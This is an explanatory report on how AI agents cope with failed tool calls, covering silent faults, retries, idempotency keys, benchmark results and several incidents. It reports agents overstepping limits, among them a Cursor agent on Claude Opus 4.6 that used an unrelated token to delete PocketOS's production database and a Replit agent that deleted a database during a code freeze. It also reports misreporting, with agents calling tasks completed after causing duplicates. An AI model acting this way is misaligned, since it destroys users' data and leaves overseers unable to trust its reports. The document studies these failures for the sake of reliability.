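More capable models seem to rarely repeat the exact same call after a failure. Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, and a reasoning counterpart of each. After a planted failure, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 13% to 22% of runs, depending on the failure, but used identical arguments each time in less than 2% of runs.

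### Failures with no error message

When a call fails silently, the agent has no error to respond to. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) mentions a real incident in which an agent received a stored copy of an error page, mistook it for content and wrote a confident analysis of it.

ToolMaze measures how well agents handle visible and silent failures on the same tasks. It has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools, covering areas such as travel, shopping and office work. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four planted faults:

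- a temporary error, such as a 503, which goes away when the agent retries
- a permanent error, such as a 404, which requires another tool
- a temporary silent fault, where the first result is wrong and a retry gives the right one
- a permanent silent fault, where the tool keeps returning wrong results

If a permanent fault leaves no other way to complete the task, the agent passes by stopping and reporting the problem.

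Zhu and colleagues made the silent faults obvious enough to catch with common sense. A product might cost −$50, or a request for Beijing's weather might return Tokyo's. Other results were internally inconsistent, such as a count of ten items beside an empty list, or a confirmed booking with no booking number.

They tested nine models from 2026 with two versions of the prompt. One described only the task. The other warned that tools may fail, told the agent to consider whether each result made sense, and asked it to stop and report any step that no tool could complete. The table shows the share of tasks that four of the models passed without and with the warning.

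| Model | No fault | Temporary error | Permanent error | Temporary silent fault | Permanent silent fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% → 76% | 27% → 40% | 6% → 28% | 6% → 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71% | 60% → 65% | 30% → 43% | 7% → 43% | 9% → 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 68% → 71% | 35% → 47% | 12% → 26% | 10% → 20% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76% | 60% → 66% | 33% → 37% | 8% → 15% | 9% → 17% |

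GPT-5.5 passed 70% of the tasks without a fault. Averaged over the four faults, it passed 31% without the warning and 44% with it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 28 points to temporary errors that a retry would have resolved. With the warning added to its prompt, it lost almost nothing. The failure to retry seen in small open models therefore seems to affect at least one much more capable model too, but a few lines in the prompt can largely prevent it.

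Silent faults were much harder. Without the warning, the four models in the table passed at most 12% of these tasks, and even with it none passed half. The warning may also make an agent reject good data when nothing is wrong. The study didn't measure this, because it used the warning only on tasks with a planted fault.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since, so the exact scores are out of date. Failures in real use are much rarer than one per task, but they can be harder to spot than a price of −$50.

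### Noticing a problem and acting on it

An agent that fails a ToolMaze task may have missed the fault, or may have noticed it and responded badly. Kraishan measured detection and response separately, using 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. He planted at most one fault in each run: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed argument, or a silently wrong result. The silent faults were subtler than ToolMaze's, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or an item dropped from a list.

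Another language model classified whether what the agent wrote after the fault treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of runs with a visible error and 58.8% of runs with a silent one. But they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that coincided with a real fault.

The three reasoning models detected faults at a rate 9 percentage points lower than their counterparts without reasoning. They changed their next call more often but completed the tasks no more reliably. Three pairs of models, all now old, are too few to show that reasoning makes agents worse at detecting faults, but the results don't support the idea that it makes them better.

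Kraishan also added an instruction to check every result briefly, with both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. The share of silent faults they detected barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. In ToolMaze, by contrast, a warning helped every model. The ToolMaze prompt gave more detail about what an agent should look for, and the faults were easier to see.

The silent faults had little effect on the final state of the simulated services. Runs with a silent fault ended in the same state as a normal run 60.4% of the time, while two normal runs ended in the same state as each other 63.3% of the time. Kraishan's faults could still have caused errors that a check of the final state would miss, because they changed only what the agent read. For example, an agent that receives the wrong fuel level for a car may leave the car's settings correct but give the user the wrong number.

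### What software can check when a result looks normal

Since agents often accept wrong results, a harness can check the results for them. Panthi and Abdelfattah built a monitor that learns rules from runs in which every tool worked. It keeps a rule only if it held in every example, and looks for regularities such as these:

- The response repeats the values in the call. If the agent asked for a calendar in `America/Los_Angeles`, the response should contain that time zone.
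- The response has all the usual fields, with the usual types of value.
- Prices and other quantities that are normally positive stay positive.
- A status is one of the values that the tool normally returns.
- Amounts agree with each other, so that an order's total matches its items.
- Dates are in a possible order, so that a booking doesn't end before it starts.

When a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result in place and adds a note with the broken rule and a list of tools the agent could call next, including the same tool. The agent can ignore the note. In a separate check on ToolMaze's harder tasks, the monitor flagged 79.6% of the silent faults and 1.4% of the normal results.

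Panthi and Abdelfattah tested it on 80 of those harder tasks with two DeepSeek V4 and two Qwen 3.7 models. It raised the average completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1%. The prompt warned the agents about faults in both conditions, so the gain was in addition to any effect of the warning.

The gain disappeared when the researchers removed the list of tools and left only the warning. With the list, a vague warning worked about as well as a precise explanation. This suggests that the agents needed help finding another way to complete the task more than they needed to know exactly what was wrong. But ToolMaze's harder tasks always include alternative tools, which makes such a list unusually useful. A company with a single payroll API may have no alternatives to list.

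The results elsewhere were mixed. In a simulated online shop, the monitor raised task completion by 14 points with one DeepSeek model and 12 with another. The measurable gain came entirely from orders with an impossible status, not from totals that didn't add up. In AppWorld, the monitor had no net effect. When the researchers planted faults modeled on real incidents, which the rules had not been designed to catch, detection fell to 46% and the agents completed no more tasks than before.

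Rules like these can only catch results that look wrong. They would miss a calendar in the wrong time zone if the agent had requested that zone, and they would miss an outdated but plausible price. To catch the outdated price, the agent would have to check it against another source.

### Recognizing and correcting mistakes

An agent also has to recognize when its own call caused the failure. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the start of a task with an error planted in the latest step. Some errors were in the call, such as the wrong tool or a bad argument, and others came from the service, such as a timeout. The models tested are now old, but few other tests measure separately how agents handle these two kinds of error.

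| Model | Judged correctly whether the call was wrong | Corrected the arguments | Repeated the call after a service error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 80% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 | 82% | 78% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% | 65% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 78% | 37% |

The models were fairly good at recognizing and correcting bad calls, but three of the four usually did not retry after a service error, much like the models in the later studies.

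GPT-4o did much worse with errors that arose during its own runs than with planted ones. Before building the benchmark, Huang and colleagues measured how often models recovered from errors on four existing sets of tasks. GPT-4o recovered from between 17% and 54% of errors, and Qwen2.5-72B from between 9% and 39%. The comparison with planted errors is rough because the tasks differ. A gap is plausible, though, because GPT-4o had simulated many of the planted errors on request, while an error in a model's own run often comes from a misunderstanding that persists when the model tries to correct the call.

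Larger models recover better, but recovery seems to improve slowly with size. Across the six open models in ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in parameters went with an 18-point rise in tasks completed without a fault but only a 5-point rise in recovery from faults. The trend is loose because the models come from several developers and differ in much more than size.

Training a model to use tools doesn't necessarily teach it to recover from failed calls. CRITICTOOL tested three small models trained specifically for agent tasks or tool use. Their overall scores ranged from 0.1% to 34%, while general models of similar size scored 44% to 59%. This may be because such training mostly shows calls that work.

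Training agents on failures looks more promising. Kraishan cites PALADIN, a 2025 project that planted errors in tool-use tasks and trained agents on examples of recovery. The trained agents recovered from 90% of the errors, while untrained agents recovered from 24%. These were execution failures, such as a tool returning an error, so the result doesn't show that the same training would help an agent notice a response that is wrong but looks normal.

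## Retrying calls whose outcome is unknown

Suppose an agent charges a customer $40 through a payment API and the call times out. If the agent gives up, the order may go unpaid, and if it sends the call again, the customer may pay twice. Retrying after a rate limit is safe, since the server has turned the request away. A timeout only means that no reply arrived in time, which can happen in at least three ways:

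- The request never reached the service, so nobody has charged the customer.
- The service charged the customer, but its reply got lost.
- The service is still processing the request and will charge the customer later.

The agent sees the same error in all three cases. The harness starts a timer when it sends the call. If the timer runs out, the harness writes the error message itself, so the message contains nothing from the server. A 500 error does come from the server, but it also leaves the call's outcome uncertain, and Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises developers to treat that outcome as unknown.

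The agent can then look for the charge, for example by listing the customer's payments. If the charge is there, only the reply got lost. If it isn't, either the request never arrived or the service is still processing it, and the agent can't tell which from the list.

### How often agents repeat an action

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran agents 25,930 times on simulated services to measure how often they repeat an action when a call's outcome is unknown. The six services handle payments, social media posts, support tickets, email, a database and software deployments. The tasks range from billing a few customers to rolling out an urgent software fix, which takes about ten writes. Each instruction ends by asking that every action happen exactly once.

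The simulation records every effect in a log that the agent can't see, and grading uses this log and the final state of the services. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, the run still counts as having a duplicate. The agent can wait, finish with a list of operations it is unsure about, or ask a simulated human operator, who knows which failed writes took effect.

Li planted twelve types of fault. Eight of them hide what happened:

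| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | How to get exactly one effect |
|---|---|---|
| Never carried out (2 types) | A timeout or a 500 error | Check, then send it again |
| Carried out, but the reply got lost (2 types) | A timeout or a 500 error | Check, then move on |
| Carried out 90 seconds after the agent sent it | A timeout | Send it again with the same idempotency key, or wait and ask the operator |
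| Carried out between 40 seconds and 2 hours later | A timeout | Send it again with the same key |
| First half of a batch carried out | A timeout | Check, then send only the missing rows |
| Carried out twice | A normal success | Send a key with the first call |

The other four failures were a brief outage, a lasting outage, a rate limit and a renamed argument. All four had clear error messages, and agents almost never caused duplicates after them.

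Li also checked that the errors didn't reveal whether the timed-out write had taken effect. The agent's first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of pairs of runs that differed only in that respect, compared with 82% of pairs in which the situation was identical.

The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate for each of nine models tested in September 2026. The second column combines lost replies, misleading 500 errors and half-finished batches, all of which an immediate check can reveal.

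| Model | A check could settle it | Request still in progress | Request delivered twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

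Li counts the first six as frontier models. When a call timed out and only the reply was missing, they repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked first. After a misleading 500 error, they repeated it in 8% of runs. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, taken together, repeated the action in 18% of runs after the timeout and 47% after the 500 error. The averages exclude GPT-4.1 because it completed only 87% of its planned runs.

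The frontier models caused duplicates in 56% of runs when the request was still in progress and in 74% when the network delivered it twice. The 74% reflects the services more than the models. A request delivered twice returns a normal success, so the agent has no reason to do anything further. Only a key sent with the first call prevents this duplicate, and the services accepted one for just two of the eleven kinds of write that needed it. Newer models could do better with requests in progress by asking the operator more often.

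Asking the agents to act exactly once also made them more careful. When Li removed that request, duplicates in cases that a check could settle rose from 12% to 22% across six models, mostly because of the weaker ones. For requests still in progress, they rose from 58% to 71%. Real users rarely add such a sentence, so agents in ordinary use may do worse than the table suggests.

The harness made little difference, as long as it left retries to the model. GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI, three agent programs in real use, had duplicates in 27% to 30% of runs, compared with 26% for a minimal loop running the same models. But some client software resends failed requests automatically before the model sees an error. When Li added this behavior, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

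### A careful check followed by a duplicate

In one of Li's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn and Weibo, open a ticket and email the release team. The LinkedIn part went like this:

1. The agent published the post on LinkedIn, and the call timed out.
2. It listed the most recent LinkedIn posts. The announcement wasn't there.
3. It published the post again, and this time the call succeeded.
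4. It listed the posts once more, presumably to confirm that there was one copy.
5. It opened the ticket, sent the email and reported the task as completed.

The first request went through ninety seconds after the agent sent it, and the announcement was then on LinkedIn twice. The check was correct, because the simulated list of LinkedIn posts is always up to date and the first post didn't exist yet when the list was checked.

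GPT-6 Astra, given the same task and fault, also found no post. It asked the operator instead of publishing again, and the announcement appeared once.

Agents' waits before the check didn't prevent duplicates. All 123 runs in which a frontier model waited at least a minute before resending the request produced a duplicate. Nearly all of these runs involved services whose lists are slow to update. The folder of sent emails, for example, can be two minutes out of date, so an email that goes out 90 seconds after the request may not appear there until three and a half minutes after the request. An agent that gets the timeout after 30 seconds and then waits two minutes will check a minute too early. The agents had allowed for the lag in the list but not for the delay in the request itself.

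### Why checking cannot be enough

Li proves that no amount of checking solves this problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in progress. The proof considers a write that has no idempotency key and creates a second effect if repeated. It compares two situations that both start with a timeout, one in which the request will never run and one in which it will run after a delay.

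1. In the first situation, the task gets done only if the agent sends the request again. Suppose the agent always does so within some time *T*, say ten minutes.
2. In the second situation, every check comes back empty until the original request runs, and for a little longer if the list lags.
3. Now suppose the original request takes longer than *T*, say an hour. For the first ten minutes, everything the agent can see is the same as in the first situation.
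4. The agent acts only on what it can see, so it sends the request again here too.
5. After an hour, the original request runs as well, and the action has happened twice.

Choosing a larger *T* doesn't help, because the original request can always take longer than *T*. The agent can avoid the duplicate only by sometimes not retrying, which leaves the task undone if the original request was lost.

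If the service guarantees that a request runs within a fixed time or not at all, the agent can wait for that time plus the lag in the list, then check. Few APIs document such a limit, according to Li, who tested waiting with an assumed limit. With a true delay of 90 seconds and an assumed limit of two minutes, 99% of runs had exactly one effect. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, an assumed limit of one hour produced exactly one effect in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. With services that accepted a key for every write, the figure was 92%, in under a minute.

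### How an idempotency key works

To use an idempotency key, the agent or harness picks a random string and sends it with the call:

```
POST /v1/payments HTTP/1.1
Host: api.example.com
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
Idempotency-Key: "8e03978e-40d5-43e8-bc93-6894a57f9324"
Content-Type: application/json

{"customer": "C-1042", "amount": 4000, "currency": "usd"}
```

If the call times out, the agent sends exactly the same request again, with the same key. This works whichever of the three explanations is true. If the first request never arrived, the second one makes the payment. If the payment has gone through, the service returns the saved result. If the first request is still in progress, the service carries out one copy and ignores the other. At most one copy takes effect because they all have the same key, and at least one does because the agent keeps trying until it gets a confirmation.

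This works only if the service keeps its side of the arrangement. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, set out most of the rules in a draft internet standard:

- The service has to recognize a key even while the first request is running. It should then answer the second request with a 409 error, and the agent can try again later.
- It should reject a key that comes back with different arguments. Otherwise a corrected payment could return the result of the old one.
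- It should publish how long it keeps keys. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours, and Stripe's *Idempotent requests* warns that a key sent after its removal starts a new request.

Li's proof that keys are sufficient adds a condition for batches. If a batch stops halfway, retrying with the same key must resume it from that point.

The draft is unfinished, and services handle keys differently. Stripe and Adyen, another payments company, use the header above, PayPal has its own header, and Square expects the key in the request body. Jena and colleagues warn that a client can't assume a server will honor a key, so an agent has to check the documentation to see whether its key has any effect.

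Even when a service honors keys, the agent may not learn whether its call succeeded. Stripe saves the first result for each key, even if it is a 500 error, and returns that result when the agent retries with the same key. This prevents a second charge, but the agent still doesn't know whether the first one went through. Stripe advises developers to look up the payment and check the messages that Stripe sends when something changes. If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, they should not retry with either the old key or a new one.

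### When every write accepts a key

Li changed the simulated services so that every write that needed an idempotency key accepted one, then reran the tests with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. The share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents used keys in 98% of runs, although the only instruction to do so was a sentence in each tool's description.

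| Fault | Few writes accept a key | Every write accepts a key |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Misleading 500 error | 21% | 6% |
| Half-finished batch | 25% | 0% |
| Request still in progress | 61% | 9% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates came from agents that misused keys. In 432 cases, agents resent a request with its original key while the first was still in progress, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. In 56 other cases, the first call had no key, so a key on the second call couldn't prevent a duplicate, and 68% ended in one. In two cases, an agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both retries caused duplicates.

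Li suggests that the harness choose one key for each intended action and replace whatever key the model writes on a retry. However, it is hard to determine which calls belong to the same action. The harness could compute the key from the arguments, but then if a user wanted two identical $40 payments, the service would make only one.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 in a separate set of simulated services. A run counted as a recovery only if the agent could also do the same task when no fault occurred. When a service carried out a write but its reply got lost, agents recovered in 21% of cases if the harness simply resent failed calls. Adding a key to every call raised this only to 33%, because just three of the twelve services' endpoints honored the keys. When all twelve did, agents recovered in 97% of cases and caused no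 duplicates.

Sah and colleagues also found that keys didn't help when a single call set off several changes and failed partway through. The agents recovered in none of the four tasks where this happened, with or without keys. A key stops the service from doing the same thing twice, but someone still has to work out which changes are missing and complete them.

### Late copies of idempotent calls

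Repeating a naturally idempotent call without a key can still do damage if the first copy arrives late, as Li (2026) shows in *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools*. The MCP project's sample file server labels its `write_file` tool as idempotent. The tool replaces a file by emptying it and then writing the new text. Li paused a call just before it emptied the file and sent a second copy, which wrote the file and reported success. When the first call resumed, it emptied the file, and anyone who opened it at that moment would have found it blank. The first call then wrote the same text again, so a test that checked only the end result would have missed the problem.

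The damage can also be permanent. If the agent retries a write and then saves a newer version, a delayed copy of the old write can overwrite the newer version. In some of Li's tests, the file ended up with the start of the old text followed by the end of the new one. He found the same problem with updates to a document database. The tests used software to pause calls at chosen points and involved no language model, so they show that such losses can happen but not how often. Still, a label such as "idempotent" means only that repeating a call has no further effect if nothing else happens in between.

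### Reporting success after a duplicate

A person could often correct a duplicate if the agent mentioned it. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs contained at least one duplicate, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them. In 80%, it also did not list any operation as uncertain.

Some of these reports are understandable, because when the network delivered a request twice, the agent saw only a normal success. Judging by the number of runs and the duplicate rates, this fault accounts for nearly half of the 1,279. Even if the agent reported success in all of those, it must also have done so in about 80% of the others, where it had received an error and could have mentioned that the first attempt might still go through.

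The agents were also not noticeably more careful with irreversible actions. They repeated emails and ticket comments without checking in 9.6% of cases and other writes in 6.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Checking before every retry

Since weaker models often forget to check, the harness can do it for them. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built a wrapper around the agent's tools that works as follows:

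1. It sends the call with an idempotency key.
2. If the result is a clear success or failure, it passes that on to the agent.
3. If the result is ambiguous, it waits briefly and checks whether the intended change has happened. A developer has to write this check for each task.
4. If the change is there, it reports success without retrying.
5. If the change is missing, it sends the call again with the same key.
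6. If the check is inconclusive, it waits and checks again, up to a limit.

They tested it in 300 runs with one of Google's small Gemini Flash-Lite models, using two simulated tasks: setting up a new customer with a welcome message, and recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, where more than a third of calls timed out, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 72% to 20% for the first task and from 76% to 20% for the second.

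The comparison is biased toward the wrapper because the ordinary agent had instructions to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out keys. The result therefore shows that checking is better than deliberately not checking. In a smaller test, a version that checked but never retried completed about 80% of tasks, compared with 72% for the full wrapper and 58% for the ordinary agent. With so few runs, the gap between 80% and 72% may be due to chance, but retrying didn't visibly help.

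Li tested the same idea with models that were free to check for themselves. Without automatic checks, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash produced exactly one effect per action in 74% to 79% of runs. With automatic checks before each retry, the range was 73% to 78%. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash improved slightly, from 59% to 62%. The two studies are compatible because a check prevents duplicates when the alternative is a blind retry, but strong models already check, and the harness can't detect a request in progress any better than they can.

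A more elaborate wrapper, which added keys where possible and told the model that the wrapper would check before any repeated call, did harm in one case. When requests were still in progress, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The model seems to have relied on a check that couldn't detect the problem.

### Whether a retry was justified

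Counting duplicates is an imperfect test because an agent that retries blindly will sometimes avoid them by luck. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) evaluates the decision itself. A model is told that a call has timed out and that a lookup found nothing, and it chooses one action: retry, retry with a key, wait, stop, or leave the matter unresolved. The software then simulates that choice in three scenarios: the original call has failed for good, is still running, or has succeeded but does not show up yet.

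A retry counts as justified only if the agent reuses a valid key for the same operation or has proof that the original call had no effect and can't have one later. An empty lookup is not such proof, so a retry without a key counts as unjustified in all three versions, although it would cause a duplicate in only two.

The tasks involve software projects, such as creating an issue or publishing a release. In the first experiment, the prompt explained exactly how keys work and gave the key of the original call, so the right answer was always to reuse it. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra did so every time. GPT-5.6 Luna, a third model in the series, also did so in all 40 attempts, until the researchers added a second key that had nothing to do with the call. The result then depended on how the prompt described that key:

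| Description of the second key | Reused the right key | Used the wrong key | Left it unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

The middle two rows have no duplicates, but in the third row Luna left nearly half of the operations unfinished although it had a safe way to complete them. A benchmark that counted only duplicates would rate the two rows equally.

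In a second experiment, the prompt offered no key and only a weak lookup. GPT-5.6 Terra still chose to retry in about 93% of cases and GPT-5.4 in about 76%, and both chose it less often when "retry" came first in the list of options. Liu and colleagues don't count these retries as mistakes, because the prompt didn't explain what a weak lookup was. The retries do suggest that models tend to treat "not found" as "didn't happen".

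RetryBench and Li's study both find that reusing the original key is safe and that using a different key gives no protection. Their results differ on how cautious models are. In RetryBench's supplementary test, which involved a single decision, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved all 128 times, but in Li's longer tasks it caused duplicates in 65% of runs when the request was still in progress. The settings differed in many ways; for example, the RetryBench models ran without reasoning. A single-decision test also can't capture later steps, when an agent that at first declined to retry may retry after all. Neither study covers the models that OpenAI released after September.

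### When the API offers neither keys nor a way to check

Some APIs, like the one for posting on X in Li's simulation, accept no idempotency key and have no endpoint that lists past actions. When such a write failed, frontier models caused duplicates in 13% of runs, compared with about 30% for writes that also lacked a key but could be looked up. The models asked the operator in 87% of runs when they had no way to check, but trusted the lookup result when they had one. This favors asking a person, but it depends on an operator who always knows the truth and answers within 15 minutes. With a real API of this kind, the operator may have no better information than the agent.

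Some writes are harmless to repeat for other reasons. In one of Sah and colleagues' tasks, the database would not apply the same change twice, so a blind retry did no damage. Li's November study uses a rule based on this idea: after a lost reply, the software continues only if it can show that neither a retry nor a late copy could alter the result. In nine short workflows, blind retries finished all nine but got three wrong, while waiting for the missing reply finished none. The rule finished six correctly and left three unresolved. However, it needs someone to describe precisely what each call does, and an agent working from an API's public documentation often lacks that description.

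Otherwise, software can only choose better among the options that are left. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, list them: look for evidence, wait, continue with parts of the task that don't depend on the uncertain call, reverse an earlier step where possible, or hand the task to a person. They gave two small models a planner that recommended the next action, while a separate filter blocked any action that might cause a duplicate. The models safely completed 30 of 58 tasks with the planner and 9 without it. But the planner had a full list of what could have gone wrong and how long each delay could last, which no real API provides. The researchers also stress that such software can't add a guarantee that the service itself doesn't give.

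The user or developer should decide in advance, for each kind of action, whether to risk a duplicate or an omission, because the agent can't infer this preference from an error message. A second reminder email is usually better than none, but a second $40 charge is usually worse than a late one. If the agent doesn't retry, it should report the call as unresolved, with the time and exact arguments, so that a person can check a bank statement later or ask the recipient.

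## Damage from calls that nobody checked

A wrong call that nothing stops can do serious damage the first time it runs. The best-documented case comes from PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

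### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion on X the next day, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, responded with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirmed the request and that the agent had found the access token on the user's machine. Most of the other details rest on Crane's account:

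1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch. Crane doesn't explain what the mismatch was.
3. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
4. It looked for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains.
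5. It sent a single request to Railway's API.
6. Railway deleted the volume at once. It contained the production database, and the volume's backups disappeared with it. By Crane's count, the deletion took nine seconds.

The request looked roughly like this:

```
POST /graphql/v2 HTTP/1.1
Host: backboard.railway.app
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN

{"query": "mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: \"3d2c42fb-...\") }"}
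```

Railway's API uses GraphQL, in which requests normally all go to one address and the body names the operation. The HTTP method and address therefore don't distinguish this call from a harmless one. The call's only argument is the volume's ID, and nothing in the request indicates whether it affects staging or production. The endpoint, argument and token were all valid, so a check against the API's specification would have let the call through.

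Crane asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's ID, and it had not read Railway's documentation on how volumes work across environments.

This reply is weak evidence. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. The agent may well have been right that it hadn't opened the documentation, since its earlier steps were probably still in the conversation. Its explanation for deleting the volume is more doubtful, because the agent wrote it afterwards, for an angry user.

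Reading the documentation would have helped the agent, but might not have prevented the deletion. Railway's API reference warned that the call permanently deletes a volume and all its data, and another page warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. An agent that had read both would have known that it couldn't reverse the call, but it might still have assumed that the volume belonged to staging. Abdelwahab himself says that an action in one Railway environment doesn't reach another, which is close to what the agent assumed. Neither he nor Crane explains how an agent working in staging ended up with the ID of a production volume.

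### What Railway recovered and changed

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, the most recent one he could use. Railway recovered the rest on April 26 or 27, depending on the report. Railway's CEO, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team had restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). A Railway employee told Chandler that much of the earlier delay came from a support engineer who believed someone was already working on the case (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*).

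The recovery was possible because Railway keeps its own copies of customers' data at another site in case of fire or hardware failure. Abdelwahab adds that the customer's backups only looked unavailable, because the API had marked them as deleted along with the volume.

Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to cancel the deletion of a volume, but its API deleted volumes immediately. After the incident, Railway added the same delay to the API and to the deletion of backups. It also promised to reconsider how it presents the different kinds of access token.

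### Five conditions and who stressed them

The agent's mistake turned into a lost database because five conditions coincided.

| Condition | At PocketOS | Who stressed it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong assumption | The agent expected to affect only staging | Railway, and Crane in his criticism of Cursor |
| A credential with too much reach | A token made for managing domains could delete storage | Crane and Railway, with different explanations |
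| An endpoint that acts at once | The API deleted the volume with no waiting period | Crane and Railway |
| No confirmation | No person saw the call before it ran | Crane |
| Backups in the same place | Deleting the volume took its backups with it | Crane; Railway pointed to its copies elsewhere |

The damage would probably have been smaller if any one of these conditions had been absent. For example, the server would have refused the token if it had covered only domains, and Crane could have canceled the deletion if it had been delayed. The last condition held only in part, so the loss lasted days and wasn't permanent.

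Crane blamed both companies, but he considered Railway's failures arguably worse because they affected every customer with live data on the platform. He complained that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive actions, when a rule in a prompt is only advice to the model. Cooper emphasized the agent's role, telling ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a token that permitted everything had called an old endpoint. Abdelwahab's post concedes more, including that Railway's process for creating tokens made it easy to give them too much access.

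Crane writes that every Railway token has full authority, but according to Abdelwahab, a customer can restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, and the token in question covered the whole account. These restrictions limit where a token works, whereas Crane wanted to limit what it can do. A token for managing the live site's domains presumably has to work in production, so restricting it to that environment might not have stopped it from deleting a production volume.

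Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company about its part in the deletion when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Press coverage also emphasized the agent's statement that it had broken an explicit rule. Chandler describes the rule as a ban on destructive or irreversible commands unless someone asks for them. Crane quotes it as banning destructive *git* commands. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command. The agent clearly violated the spirit of the rule, but a model that follows instructions literally could have obeyed it and still deleted the database.

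People made mistakes with the same endpoint. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer with two conflicting volumes deleted the one that held production data. The customer's request for help, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), mentions no AI agent. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. So the company knew how its endpoint behaved, but changed it only after an agent had used it.

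### Other routes to the same loss

Other agents have destroyed production data through quite different mistakes.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was testing an agent from Replit, a platform for building software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live company database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to make changes, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without a person's approval. When questioned, the agent said it had panicked after some database queries came back empty. This explanation deserves as much caution as the one Crane received. The agent didn't need to find a credential or misjudge an environment to cause this damage, because the prohibition existed only as text and its access still allowed the deletion. The details come from Lemkin's posts on social media, though Replit's CEO responded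 to them publicly.

An AI agent deleted the entire production database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, published an account in March 2026, which Chandler summarizes. Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a new website on infrastructure that the course platform also used. The agent was working through Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure, and Grigorev had let it run the destructive step as well as the planning. Amazon, which hosted the data, restored it within 24 hours after he upgraded to a faster level of support.

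This is Grigorev's own account, and he puts much of the blame on himself. His countermeasures were backups, daily tests that he can restore them, and deletion protection in the infrastructure, none of which involves the agent.

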